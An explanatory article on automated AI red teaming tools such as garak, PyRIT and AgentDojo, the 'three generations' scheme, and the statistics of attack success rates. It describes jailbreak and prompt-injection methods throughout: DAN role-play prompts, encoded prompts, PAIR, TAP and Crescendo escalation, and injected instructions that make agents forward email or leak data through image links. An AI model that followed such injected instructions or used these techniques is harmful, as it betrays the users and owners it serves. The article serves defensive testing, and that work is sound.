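# Three generations of AI red teaming tools: fixed prompt lists, adaptive attacks and reconnaissance-driven agent testing

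## What an AI red teaming tool does, and the three generations

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system on its owner's behalf to find its failures before anyone else does. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, trace the term to warfare and cybersecurity, where it covers offensive work that exposes a system's weaknesses. These systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, which take in text and produce text, so attacking them mostly involves writing. NVIDIA describes red teaming as people giving inputs to a generative model to see whether they can push its outputs outside acceptable standards.

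People at first wrote attack prompts by hand. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that its red team moved from fully manual probing to red teaming with automated support. One reason is the number of possible attacks. Another is that a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time, and testers have to repeat it many times to estimate how likely it is to succeed. Automation is one of the team's eight lessons. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) highlights two others, that human oversight remains indispensable and that red teaming differs from benchmarking.

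Tools that automate AI red teaming differ mainly in how they choose what to send to the target. Some replay a fixed list of prompts, some revise the attack based on the target's answers, and some begin by finding out what the target connects to. Fogel (2026), in *Agentic Red Teaming*, a post for the company Pillar Security, presents these as three generations in the market's evolution. All three use much the same underlying components.

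### The parts of a tool

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, February 2022) describes a very simple version. One language model wrote half a million questions, a DeepMind chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a smaller model trained to recognise offensive language) checked the replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 of them, or 3.7%. Later tools elaborate on this arrangement, and five parts are enough to describe them.

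The *target* is the system that a test attacks. It can be a bare model, an application with a model inside it, or an agent, which is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as search, email or code execution. garak, an open-source scanner that NVIDIA maintains, can test anything that takes text and returns text, even a plain Python function.

The *attack generator* supplies the messages. It can be as simple as a file of prompts. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes Microsoft's open-source toolkit of the same name, whose "converters" can rewrite a prompt before it is sent by encoding it in Base64 or Morse code, translating it, changing its tone or turning it into an image. A second language model can also write the attacks from scratch.

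The *channel* carries the attack to the target. It is usually the model's programming interface (API), but PyRIT can also email an attack or place it on a web page that a model may read. Fogel points out that many finished products summarise or trim a conversation before the model receives it. A test through the API skips that step, so an attack may work in the test and fail in the product, or the other way round.

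The *oracle* determines whether the attack succeeded. It may search the reply for a telltale phrase, apply a trained classifier, or ask another language model, which is then called a judge. Perez and colleagues mention a simpler kind, a short function that checks a reply for a social security number.

The last step is the *report*. garak produces a log of every prompt, reply and verdict, a separate file of successful attacks, and a summary page that groups results by a published taxonomy such as the OWASP Top 10, a security organisation's list of the main classes of vulnerability. The main figure is usually the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack succeeds. Srivastava and colleagues call it the standard metric of the field, but warn that it describes a single session and may differ in the next. They also advise against ranking different applications by ASR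 alone, because the figure means little unless the prompts suit the application, such as banking prompts for a bank's chatbot.

The vocabularies collide, most confusingly in garak, where "generator" means the target.

| Part | Perez and colleagues | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | target LM | generator | target |
| Attack generator | red LM | probes, varied by "buffs" | datasets, converters, attacker model |
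| Channel | direct query | the generator's connector | target (also email or web page) |
| Oracle | red team classifier | detector | scorer |
| Report | set of failing cases | logs and summary page | memory, with export |

A further piece of code runs the whole loop: a harness in garak, an orchestrator in PyRIT.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and agents

A jailbreak gets a model past its safety training. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, formally define the attacker's problem as finding a prompt P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is a response sampled from the target given P. JUDGE returns 1 if the pair counts as a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, so whether an attack succeeds under this definition depends on the judge.

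In a direct prompt injection, the user's input overrides the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application's developer places ahead of the conversation. This is a failure even when the output is harmless in itself, such as a password, because the model has broken the developer's rule. Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried the PyRIT toolkit on Gandalf, a game in which a chatbot guards a password behind system prompts, block-lists and filters that grow stricter over ten levels. With GPT-4o as the attacking model, PyRIT obtained the passwords for levels one to four.

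In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the model will read on a user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The user is the victim, and the attacker doesn't need to converse with the model. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, attribute the weakness to the fact that LLMs operate directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data.

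The immediate result of attacking a chatbot that can only produce text is bad text. An agent can also act, so a successful injection lets an outsider use its tools with the user's authority to send out private data or run code. Testers therefore have to consider attacks in anything a tool returns, and look for harm that a check of the reply would miss. In one of Fogel's cases, the reply looks harmless as raw text but contains an image link, and when the user's screen loads the image, it sends out data contained in the link's address. An agent may also complete the user's task and answer normally, but still have forwarded a confidential email.

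### AgentDojo

Several research groups study this situation with AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates an office suite (email, calendar and cloud drive), a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. Each has dummy data and tools that read or change it.

Every test case pairs a user task with an injection task. The user might ask how many appointments there are today, while the attacker wants a security code sent to an outside address. The benchmark inserts the attacker's instruction into a placeholder in the data, for example in the body of an email, and the agent then works on the user's request. When the agent finishes, a short program inspects the state of the environment to check whether the attacker's goal was achieved, and another checks whether the agent did what the user wanted. Debenedetti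 and colleagues chose not to use a language model for scoring because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

The first version of *AgentDojo* had 629 cases, made by pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting (40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9). *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900. Most of the growth seems to come from the office suite, which went from 6 injection tasks to 14 in the version included in Inspect Evals, a UK government library of evaluations. The US AI Safety Institute has also added tasks that give the agent a terminal.

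A run produces three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it solves the user's task, without harmful side effects, despite the injection. The targeted ASR is the share in which the attacker's goal is achieved. On the public leaderboard, GPT-4o (May 2024) scores 69%, 50% and 48%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) scores 89%, 77% and 7%. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weak models failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. The later Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't fit that pattern, since it solves more user tasks than GPT-4o and far fewer of the attacks on it succeed.

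Inspect Evals measured an ASR of 31% for GPT-4o, while the leaderboard lists 48% for nominally the same attack. The same page mentions stronger, unreleased attacks developed by the American and British institutes. The 7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore describes its resistance to one well-known attack, and a better attack might succeed much more often. Success rates also vary widely around the average. In the original experiments on GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, probably because the attacker controls much of what the tools return there. Attacks never succeeded on one travel task that required two unrelated harmful acts.

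AgentDojo is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models from six providers on all four of its suites. Each user task in the benchmark comes with the sequence of tool calls that solves it, so researchers can place the injection where the agent will read it. But someone testing a company's own agent may not have this list, and would first have to find out what the agent reads and what it can change.

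### Pillar's scheme

That preliminary work is what defines the newest of the three generations in Fogel's post, which Pillar published on 18 May 2026.

Generation 1 is static prompt fuzzing, in which open-source tools send predefined prompts to a model without using any information about the application around it or the tools it can call. Generation 2 consists of adaptive conversational attacks, which run over several steps and adjust to interim results. Some of these tools also send the target questions about what it can do. Fogel complains that the routine is still to point the tool at a target, run the attack strategies and grade the text that comes back. Test coverage still depends on how varied the prompts are.

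Generation 3 starts with reconnaissance. The tester establishes which tools the agent connects to, with what permissions, where data flows and which other agents depend on it. The next step is threat modelling, or working out which reachable paths could do serious damage, and the tester attacks only after that. The tester can then report the whole route from entry point to data, as in Fogel's example of a customer-support agent through which an outsider could trigger a software deployment.

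Fogel calls this last step "methodological, not architectural". A generation 3 tool needs no component beyond the five parts, but the tester does different work before the first attack and chooses that attack on different grounds. A team could in principle test this way with an existing toolkit, provided it drew up the map itself. The post also ties reconnaissance to a separate demand, that tests go through the product's real interface instead of the API, and Fogel describes that gap as architectural. But a tester can do either without the other, by mapping an agent thoroughly and attacking through the API, or by working through the real interface with no map. Fogel also concedes that PyRIT can already drive a browser.

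Pillar sells generation 3 testing, and the post ends by inviting readers to book an assessment with its product, RedGraph. The post reports no experiment, so its claim that static tools produce "high noise, low signal" is a vendor's opinion of the alternatives to its own product, though it may well be right.

Dreadnode, another company, divides the field differently. Its paper *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) groups PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo as libraries that an operator must program or configure. It contrasts these with Dreadnode's own agent, which takes a goal in plain language and assembles the test from more than 45 attacks, 450 transforms and 130 scorers. In both schemes, the company's own product falls in the more advanced group.

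### The scheme as history

The scheme does not hold up well as a sequence of periods. Perez and colleagues had already gone beyond one-off questions in 2022. They trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies, and the rate of such replies rose from 3.7% to over 40%. The increase came partly from repetition, as 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". They also ran dialogues of up to 16 turns, in which the attacking model wrote each message with the target's previous replies as context. In October 2023 Chao and colleagues published PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites its prompt using the target's response and score.

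The paper on garak appeared only in June 2024, though most of the tool's probes follow a set plan and so fit generation 1. Publication dates slightly exaggerate the gap, since the *garak* page on piwheels, a Python package index, lists versions from July 2023, some months before PAIR. The 2022 work still predates those versions by more than a year. In fairness to Fogel, fixed tests did come first in research, because Perez and colleagues offered their method as a complement to handwritten test cases. Reconnaissance also predates 2026, as penetration testers, who attack ordinary computer networks with the owner's permission, have long begun by mapping them.

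A single tool can also span more than one generation. Derczynski and colleagues concede that a fixed plan can make an audit brittle, so garak includes a probe in which a trained attacker model converses with the target. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* advertises "static, dynamic, and adaptive probes". PyRIT includes collections of fixed prompts as well as PAIR and several multi-turn attacks, and a user can run either kind of test on the same target.

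The three generations are better understood as coexisting kinds of testing. They differ in what guides the next attack: a list written in advance, the target's earlier answers, or a map of what the target can reach. A team can use all three on one agent in the same week, largely with the same software.

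## Replaying fixed prompt lists

Most of garak's probes send the same messages whatever the target answers, so a single run shows how a tool replays a list. The current release in June 2026 was version 0.15.0. NVIDIA's instructions for it include a simple example that tests whether GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, is vulnerable to a prompt called DAN 11.0. DAN stands for "do anything now", and DAN prompts, which people have long shared online, tell the model to play a character that ignores its rules.

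### One run, step by step

To run garak, the user types a command that specifies the target and the probe. A garak probe is code that supplies prompts for one kind of weakness and lists the detectors suited to it. If the user doesn't choose a probe, garak runs all those enabled by default.

The probe turns each prompt into an "attempt", a record that will also hold the replies. Any buffs the user has loaded then rewrite the attempts, for example by paraphrasing them or putting them in lower case. According to garak's documentation, a standard probe completes the whole list of attempts before it contacts the target. No prompt depends on an earlier reply, so the tool can send many at once.

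The generator then passes each prompt to the target and by default collects ten replies. A harness passes these to the detectors. For DAN prompts, the detectors search for phrases such as "Developer Mode" or "successfully jailbroken", which suggest that the model has accepted the role. Another detector checks the names of software packages in the target's code against a public index to find packages that don't exist. An attacker could publish a malicious package under such a name and wait for people to install it. Detectors make mistakes, so the counts contain errors too.

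Finally, an evaluator prints one row for each detector. A row ending in 840/840 means that all 840 of the target's replies passed, with ten replies to each of 84 prompts. If even one reply fails, garak marks the row as a failure and prints the failure rate.

The share of bad replies can make a target look safer than it is. Suppose that five prompts get five replies each, and each prompt succeeds once. The overall success rate is 20%, but an attacker who keeps trying will get through with every one of the five. For this reason the developers added a figure called hit@k, which they explain in garak's *Reporting*. It estimates the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, averaged over the prompts. For a prompt with c successes in n replies, the estimate is

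hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the example this gives 20% for one try, 60% for three and 100% for five.

The summary page also compares the target with a set of recently tested models. It gives a Z-score, which is the target's distance from their average in standard deviations, and converts the Z-score and the plain pass rate into grades from 1 (worst) to 5. When garak combines several grades, it keeps the lowest so that good results can't hide a bad one.

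### The probes that are no longer static

Several of garak's current probes use the target's last reply to write the next prompt.

| Probe | What determines the next prompt | On by default |
|---|---|---|
| TAPCached | a file of prompts that TAP produced earlier | yes |
| atkgen.Tox | a small attacker model, which responds to the target's reply | yes |
| PAIR | an attacker model, guided by the target's reply and a score | no |
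| TAP | the same, with several lines of attack and the weak ones dropped | no |
| GOAT | an attacker model that plans each turn of a conversation | no |
| Agent Breaker | an attacker model that studies the agent's tools and its own failed attempts | no |

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) needs two language models besides the target, one to write attacks and a capable one to rank them. For users who can't run the extra models, garak's developers supply TAPCached, which replays attacks that TAP has already found. TAPCached is on by default and TAP is off, so if TAP's name appears in the results of a default scan, the scan probably ran a fixed list.

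NVIDIA's table of probes lists the adaptive atkgen.Tox among the defaults. But the probe's attacker model is a version of GPT-2, and the instructions for version 0.15.0 describe the probe as a prototype that keeps little memory of the conversation. A default scan is therefore still mostly static, and users who want a serious adaptive test have to select one by name.

Agent Breaker departs furthest from the original design. It reads a description of the agent's tools from a file, or asks the agent for one, then writes attacks for each tool in turn, with up to five attempts per tool. This is a modest form of reconnaissance. According to garak's documentation, the probe checks whether an attack succeeded by talking to the agent, so it could miss an action the agent takes but doesn't mention.

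### Replay and fuzzing

Fogel's name for the first generation, "static prompt fuzzing", conflates two methods. In software testing, fuzzing means feeding a program many generated or altered inputs to see which make it fail, whereas a tool that replays a list sends its prompts unaltered. Garak's buffs bring it closer to fuzzing, and Derczynski and colleagues themselves make the comparison. But a buff rewrites prompts before the target has answered any of them, so it can't choose changes based on which ones work.

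GPTFuzzer, which Yu, Lin and Xing released in 2023, is an early example of true fuzzing for language models. It starts with a pool of human-written jailbreak templates. In each round it picks a template and has a language model alter it, for instance by rephrasing it, shortening it or combining it with another. It then inserts a harmful question, sends the result to the target and uses a classifier to judge the reply. If the attack succeeds, the new template joins the pool and can be altered in later rounds. Over many rounds the pool fills with templates that work on this target.

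Derczynski and colleagues suggest that developers could add GPTFuzzer to garak as a buff. Because buffs alter prompts before garak sends the first one, a simple version would still produce a useful, longer list of prompts, but it couldn't use the results of earlier prompts to find more effective ones. The full GPTFuzzer uses this feedback, so it belongs with the adaptive attacks even though it starts from a fixed list.

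### What fixed lists do well

Fixed lists take little compute, and the tester knows the number of calls beforehand. Eighty-four prompts with ten replies each need 840 calls to the target, and searching the replies for key phrases adds almost no compute. An adaptive probe also has to run an attacker model and often a judge. The number of calls can multiply too. For example, garak's multi-turn probes continue from every distinct reply, so at ten replies a turn, one opening message can lead to ten second messages and a hundred third messages, until a cap stops the run.

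A tester can also run the same list against two versions of a system, so that any difference in the results doesn't come from a difference in the prompts. Garak's scores are best suited to this kind of comparison. In garak's *FAQ*, the maintainers answer "No" when asked whether the results are scientifically valid, explaining that the scores share no common scale and that comparing one probe's score with another's is meaningless. But a single probe's scores for last month's model and this month's do share a scale, provided the tester keeps the same version of garak. The plain pass rate is safer to compare than the Z-score, which can also move when the set of comparison models changes.

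Even then, a model can score better without being safer. In an NVIDIA example that hid prompts in text encodings, an older GPT-3 model failed on only two of the encodings, while the newer ChatGPT was much more susceptible. The older model probably did better because it couldn't decode most of the messages.

Fixed lists are most useful as regression tests, which software developers run after every change to check that old faults haven't returned. Companies update models while they are in service, sometimes from one day to the next, and an update that improves one behaviour can bring back a vulnerability in another. A team can turn garak's file of successful attacks into a new probe and run it before each release. It can do the same with attacks found by an adaptive tool or a human tester.

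If an old jailbreak starts working again, but only one time in five, the chance that ten replies all miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If it works one time in twenty, that chance rises to 60%, and the team would need 59 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Ten replies are a reasonable default for a broad scan, but more would be sensible for a short list of known and serious failures.

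### How lists age

A regression test should pass once the developers have fixed the fault. People go wrong when they treat a pass on a public prompt list as evidence of general safety.

Derczynski and colleagues compare the aging of a fixed prompt list to the "rot" of older machine learning datasets. Developers fix the problems that a set of prompts exposes, and the set becomes easier. Prompts published on the web may also end up in a model's training data. Meanwhile, attackers move on to other techniques. Scores keep rising while less and less of the list resembles current attacks.

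Derczynski and colleagues' own attack generator ran into this problem. They trained GPT-2 to play the attacker, using a public Anthropic dataset of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model, and kept only the exchanges that had ended in toxic replies. In twenty short conversations with each target, a classifier flagged 17% of GPT-2's replies, 10.5% of GPT-3's, 1% of GPT-3.5's and 2.9% of GPT-4's. Some of that drop may be real improvement. But other developers had used the same dataset to train models on what not to say, and Derczynski and colleagues accept that it had gone somewhat stale. The figures don't show how much each explanation contributed, but they suggest that an adaptive tool can also become less effective over time if its attacker learned from old attacks.

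Sending each prompt both as published and in paraphrase can help a tester distinguish general resistance to an attack from resistance to its published wording. If the published version fails and the paraphrase works, the target has probably learned to resist only that wording. A private list also helps while it stays private, because the target is unlikely to have been trained on its prompts.

### What the list leaves out

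A fixed list is also the same for every application. This causes false alarms as well as misses, because a reply that would be a serious failure in one product can be normal service in another. Derczynski and colleagues even argue that if the owner has set no policy on what a model may do, there is no security failure to find. Similarly, garak's developers note that a model that agrees to write malicious code is a greater concern if the surrounding system will also run it. The scan reports the code whether or not the system would run it, so someone who knows the system has to judge how serious the result is.

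Garak's developers are trying to build some of this knowledge into the tool. *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* separates an attack's technique, such as a role-play about a grandmother, from its intent, the behaviour it tries to bring about. The scanner can then try one technique on many behaviours. It is also meant to check how the target responds to a plain request, since a jailbreak hasn't achieved anything if the model would have given the same reply without it. As of July 2026, the developers called the feature experimental and incomplete. Even a finished version wouldn't find out which databases an agent can read or whose permissions it uses, because it would deal only with which behaviours the owner permits.

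Derczynski and colleagues say that garak measures how easily someone can draw certain behaviour out of a language model and doesn't deal with security problems in the wider system, such as code execution or insufficient access controls. Suppose a company's support agent will show any customer's order to anyone who gives the order number. The fault is in the permissions, so a detector that looks for toxic text or a DAN persona finds nothing wrong, because the agent answers politely and accurately and no jailbreak takes place.

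Derczynski and colleagues list further limits that apply even to the model testing garak was built for. Nobody can know the full set of weaknesses even for one model, so garak can't fully assess a model's security. Its detectors may need checking by hand for each new model, because the wording of replies differs between models. In 2024 the probes were in English only. Derczynski and colleagues recommend using the tool as part of an assessment by people and alongside other security software. Much of Fogel's criticism applies to anyone who treats such a scan as a complete test of an agent, which they advise against.

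### What 500 failed prompts prove

Fogel predicts that auditors will give more weight to tests of an agent's tools, permissions and data flows than to a report that a model resisted 500 adversarial prompts. Simple statistics can show how much evidence such a report provides.

Suppose that a tester draws 500 prompts independently and at random from some large population of attacks, sends each one once, and none succeeds. If the true success rate across that population is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

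(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%.

For a large number n of prompts, the bound is roughly 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

Even at a success rate of 0.6%, an attacker who kept drawing prompts from the same population would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once within about 116 tries, and a 95% chance within about 500. The clean test can't rule out a rate this high, though the true rate may be lower.

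Garak's 840 clean replies came from only 84 prompts, so the bound is weaker than it looks. The rule gives 0.36% if a tester treats the replies as 840 independent trials. But if each prompt either always works or never works on this target, ten replies to it give no more information than one, and the bound is about 3.6%. The right figure is somewhere between the two, and it is higher still if some prompts are variations on a single idea.

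garak's own confidence intervals are of little help in this case. By default the tool calculates them by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the observed results over and over to see how much the rate varies. When the observed results contain no successes, none of the new samples can contain any either. The plain method then gives an interval from zero to zero, and the tester has to work out the 3/n bound separately.

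The most problematic assumption is random sampling, because garak's prompts weren't drawn at random from all possible attacks. Developers and researchers collected them, often choosing ones that had worked on an earlier model. The 0.6% bound therefore applies only to prompts like those on the list, and it doesn't limit the success rate of techniques the list lacks. Adding another 500 prompts of the same kind would halve the bound to 0.3% but still wouldn't cover those techniques. Real attackers don't choose prompts at random either, since they can read a refusal, work out what triggered it and change their next message.

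## Attacks that adapt over attempts and turns

Adaptive tools automatically rewrite a prompt after a refusal, as a person would. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes the common structure as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores the target's responses, selects the most promising candidates and updates its approach before proposing more.

The score has to show more than whether an attempt succeeded. If every failure scores zero, the attacker can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, and the loop is little better than random guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a separate critic model rate each attempt from 1 to 10, and they also showed the attacker model what the target had done.

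An attacker can use this feedback to start a new attempt, looking for a wording that the target happens to accept. The attacker can also continue the same conversation and exploit the target's tendency to build on what has already been said.

### Adapting between attempts

PAIR's attacker model rewrites its prompt based on the target's reply and a judge model's score from 1 to 10. The attacker model can see its earlier prompts, but the target can't because each prompt starts a new chat. Several of these searches run in parallel, so one poor starting idea doesn't use up the whole query budget.

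Mehrotra and colleagues published TAP in December 2023, two months after PAIR. It turns the search into a tree. In each round, the attacker model writes several variations of each prompt kept from the previous round, and an evaluator model discards any that have drifted from the goal. The target answers the rest, and only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. This requires fewer calls to the target but more to the attacker and evaluator.

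The search attack that Nasr and colleagues built in 2025 is similar to both but larger in scale. It keeps a pool of past attempts, which Gemini 2.5 Pro uses to write eight new candidates at a time. The pool has separate places for prompts of different lengths and degrees of diversity, so variations on one good idea don't crowd out the rest.

Unlike these three methods, reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself, making successful approaches more likely. Perez and colleagues had already used it in 2022. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the attacker gets five tries per session and runs 32 sessions on each case, and training reinforces the approaches from sessions that did better than the others. The attacker can improve suddenly. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, it failed almost completely at first, then found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly refined them.

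### Escalating within one conversation

Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers published in 2024, begins with a harmless question on the same subject as the forbidden request and moves towards that request in small steps. Each message builds on the target's last answer. If the target refuses, the tool removes the refused exchange from the history and tries a different step. A tester can remove exchanges through an API, where the caller supplies the history, but many finished products don't let users do this.

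GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Tester), which Pavlova and colleagues published in October 2024, follows a less fixed plan. Its attacker model starts with descriptions of several known jailbreak techniques. Before each message, it writes out its observations about the last reply and the technique, or combination of techniques, to try next.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that gradual attacks work because many safety mechanisms are most reliable when one message states the harmful aim openly. In a gradual attack, each message may look innocent, and the model has already accepted much of the framing by the time the aim is clear.

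The timing of a multi-turn attack matters more than its length. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations that had ended in a jailbreak by deleting one earlier exchange at a time and regenerating the target's final answer. The jailbreak survived 53% of the deletions. Successful conversations usually began with safe messages and became more harmful later, while failed ones often became harmful too early or stayed harmless too long. The right pace also depended on the target. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from an early refusal, but attacks on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b rarely did.

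### How PyRIT assembles an attack

PyRIT builds these attacks by arranging the same parts in different ways. The user supplies an objective, a target, a scorer and an attacker model with instructions on strategy. The orchestrator gets a message from the attacker model, runs it through any converters, sends it to the target and passes the reply to the scorer. It sends the reply and the scorer's result back to the attacker model, and repeats this until the scorer reports success or the attack reaches its turn limit.

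To run PAIR or TAP, the orchestrator sends each prompt in a new conversation and keeps the search history on the attacker's side. To run Crescendo, it continues a single conversation and backtracks whenever it detects a refusal. The same target, converters and scorer work in both cases, so it is fairly easy to compare two attacks on one product.

PyRIT's memory stores prompts and replies, so a tester can work out how many attempts each success took. Without such records, a published success rate can be impossible to compare with another.

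### What repetition does to the success rate

Suppose that each attempt on a test case succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. As in the calculation for 500 failed prompts, k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If an attack has a p = 1% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k = 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

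Real test cases differ in difficulty, though, so putting their average success rate into the formula overstates the result. Suppose half of them have p = 2% and the other half can't be broken at all. The average for one attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has broken 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, of the breakable half and none of the rest, which is 43% overall. More attempts can never raise that figure above 50%.

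Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by assuming that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N,

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. A small α means that many cases are close to unbreakable, so the curve rises slowly. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that they use in a simulation, a single attempt succeeds 9% of the time on average. The simple formula would predict 99.99% after 100 attempts, but the Beta model gives about 74%, and only 89% after 1,000. From 100 attempts per case, their best method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage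 points.

Which of two attacks works better can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that simple random changes to the text did worse than an attack called ADV-LLM on one attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A tester who reports only ASR@1 would misjudge which of the two works better for an adversary who keeps trying.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The winning method was scored on the best of 392 replies to each request, and its rival on a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies very random, and got at least one successful reply for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study with a slightly different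 judge, the best of 17 specialised jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model. The 83% probably exaggerates the danger, because they found that many of the supposedly harmful requests broke no reasonable policy. But the result still shows that a sophisticated attack should have to beat plain repetition.

Repeating an attack helps only if the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a run in which the attack produced only one prompt per request and the target's randomness was switched off, so a hundred attempts were nearly identical. The paper recommends routinely counting the distinct replies.

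Adaptive attempts aren't independent either, since each one uses the results of the last. The general formula is

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ),

where pᵢ is the chance that attempt i succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. With plain repetition this chance falls over time, because the easy cases drop out. In the example with half the cases unbreakable, it starts at 1% and is down to 0.24% by the hundredth attempt. An adaptive attack is worth its extra cost if learning from failures makes up for that decline.

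### One turn or several

Multi-turn attacks may succeed more often just because they get more tries, though people often credit the conversation. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% over five turns and 35% for a single turn. If all requests were equally hard, five independent attempts at 35% each would succeed at least once 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88%, of the time. Requests probably vary in difficulty, which would lower that 88%, so the conversation may still have helped, but the size of that effect can't be determined from these two figures.

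He, Wen and colleagues offer a better comparison, in which the attacks make roughly similar numbers of calls to the target. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of strategies, and PAIR both put the whole attack in one prompt. Crescendo and ActorAttack spread the attack over several turns, and ActorAttack approaches a topic through people and things connected with it. The ranges cover three sets of harmful requests.

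| Attack | Turns | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | one | 69–74% | 45–51% | 3–5% | 41% |
| PAIR | one | 23–35% | 20–35% | 3–5% | 20% |
| ActorAttack | several | 35–42% | 30–42% | 27–41% | 37% |
| Crescendo | several | 48–64% | 20–23% | 7–11% | 29% |

The attack in the table that does best on average uses a single turn. But on gpt-oss-20b, both single-turn attacks almost always fail, while the multi-turn ActorAttack succeeds about a third of the time. A team that tested this model only with single prompts would badly overestimate its safety.

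Other results are also mixed. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to manipulate another agent reached a peak success rate of 73% with one message and 77% with up to three, although the single-message version had more text to work with. Both versions settled on short, direct prompts. In *MultiBreak* (2026), conversations exposed more failures than single prompts with the same aims. But those aims came from a collection of multi-turn attacks, which may bias the comparison towards conversations.

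*M2S* (2025) rewrites human-made multi-turn jailbreaks as single prompts, for example as a numbered list, and reports that they remain effective. If so, the effect comes more from the content of the messages than from their delivery over time. An attacker may still need the conversation to discover which content works.

Budgets change the ranking of multi-turn attacks as well. Zhang and colleagues cut the number of interactions with the target from 50 to 10, limited retries and ruled out restarts. Success rates for three of the five attacks fell by 12 to 36 percentage points, depending on the target, while Crescendo's changed by at most five. With the tight budget and a stricter definition of success, Crescendo was the best attack on three of four targets, succeeding 67% of the time on GPT-4o but only 18% on GPT-5. These results give no reason to prefer conversations to single prompts in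 general, but a tester who doesn't know the target's weaknesses should try both.

### Twelve defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which usually used fixed prompts or weak automated attacks. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

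There were four types of defence. Some added instructions to the prompt, some retrained the model on known attacks, some used a separate model to filter suspicious text, and some hid a secret check that an injection was supposed to disturb. The researchers chose attacks to suit the defences. For example, they used reinforcement learning against most of the jailbreak defences and search against the injection defences they tested on AgentDojo.

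Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching show the change most clearly. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. According to the paper's summary, attack success rose from as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attack to above 95% with the search attack. The detailed results are more varied.

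| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

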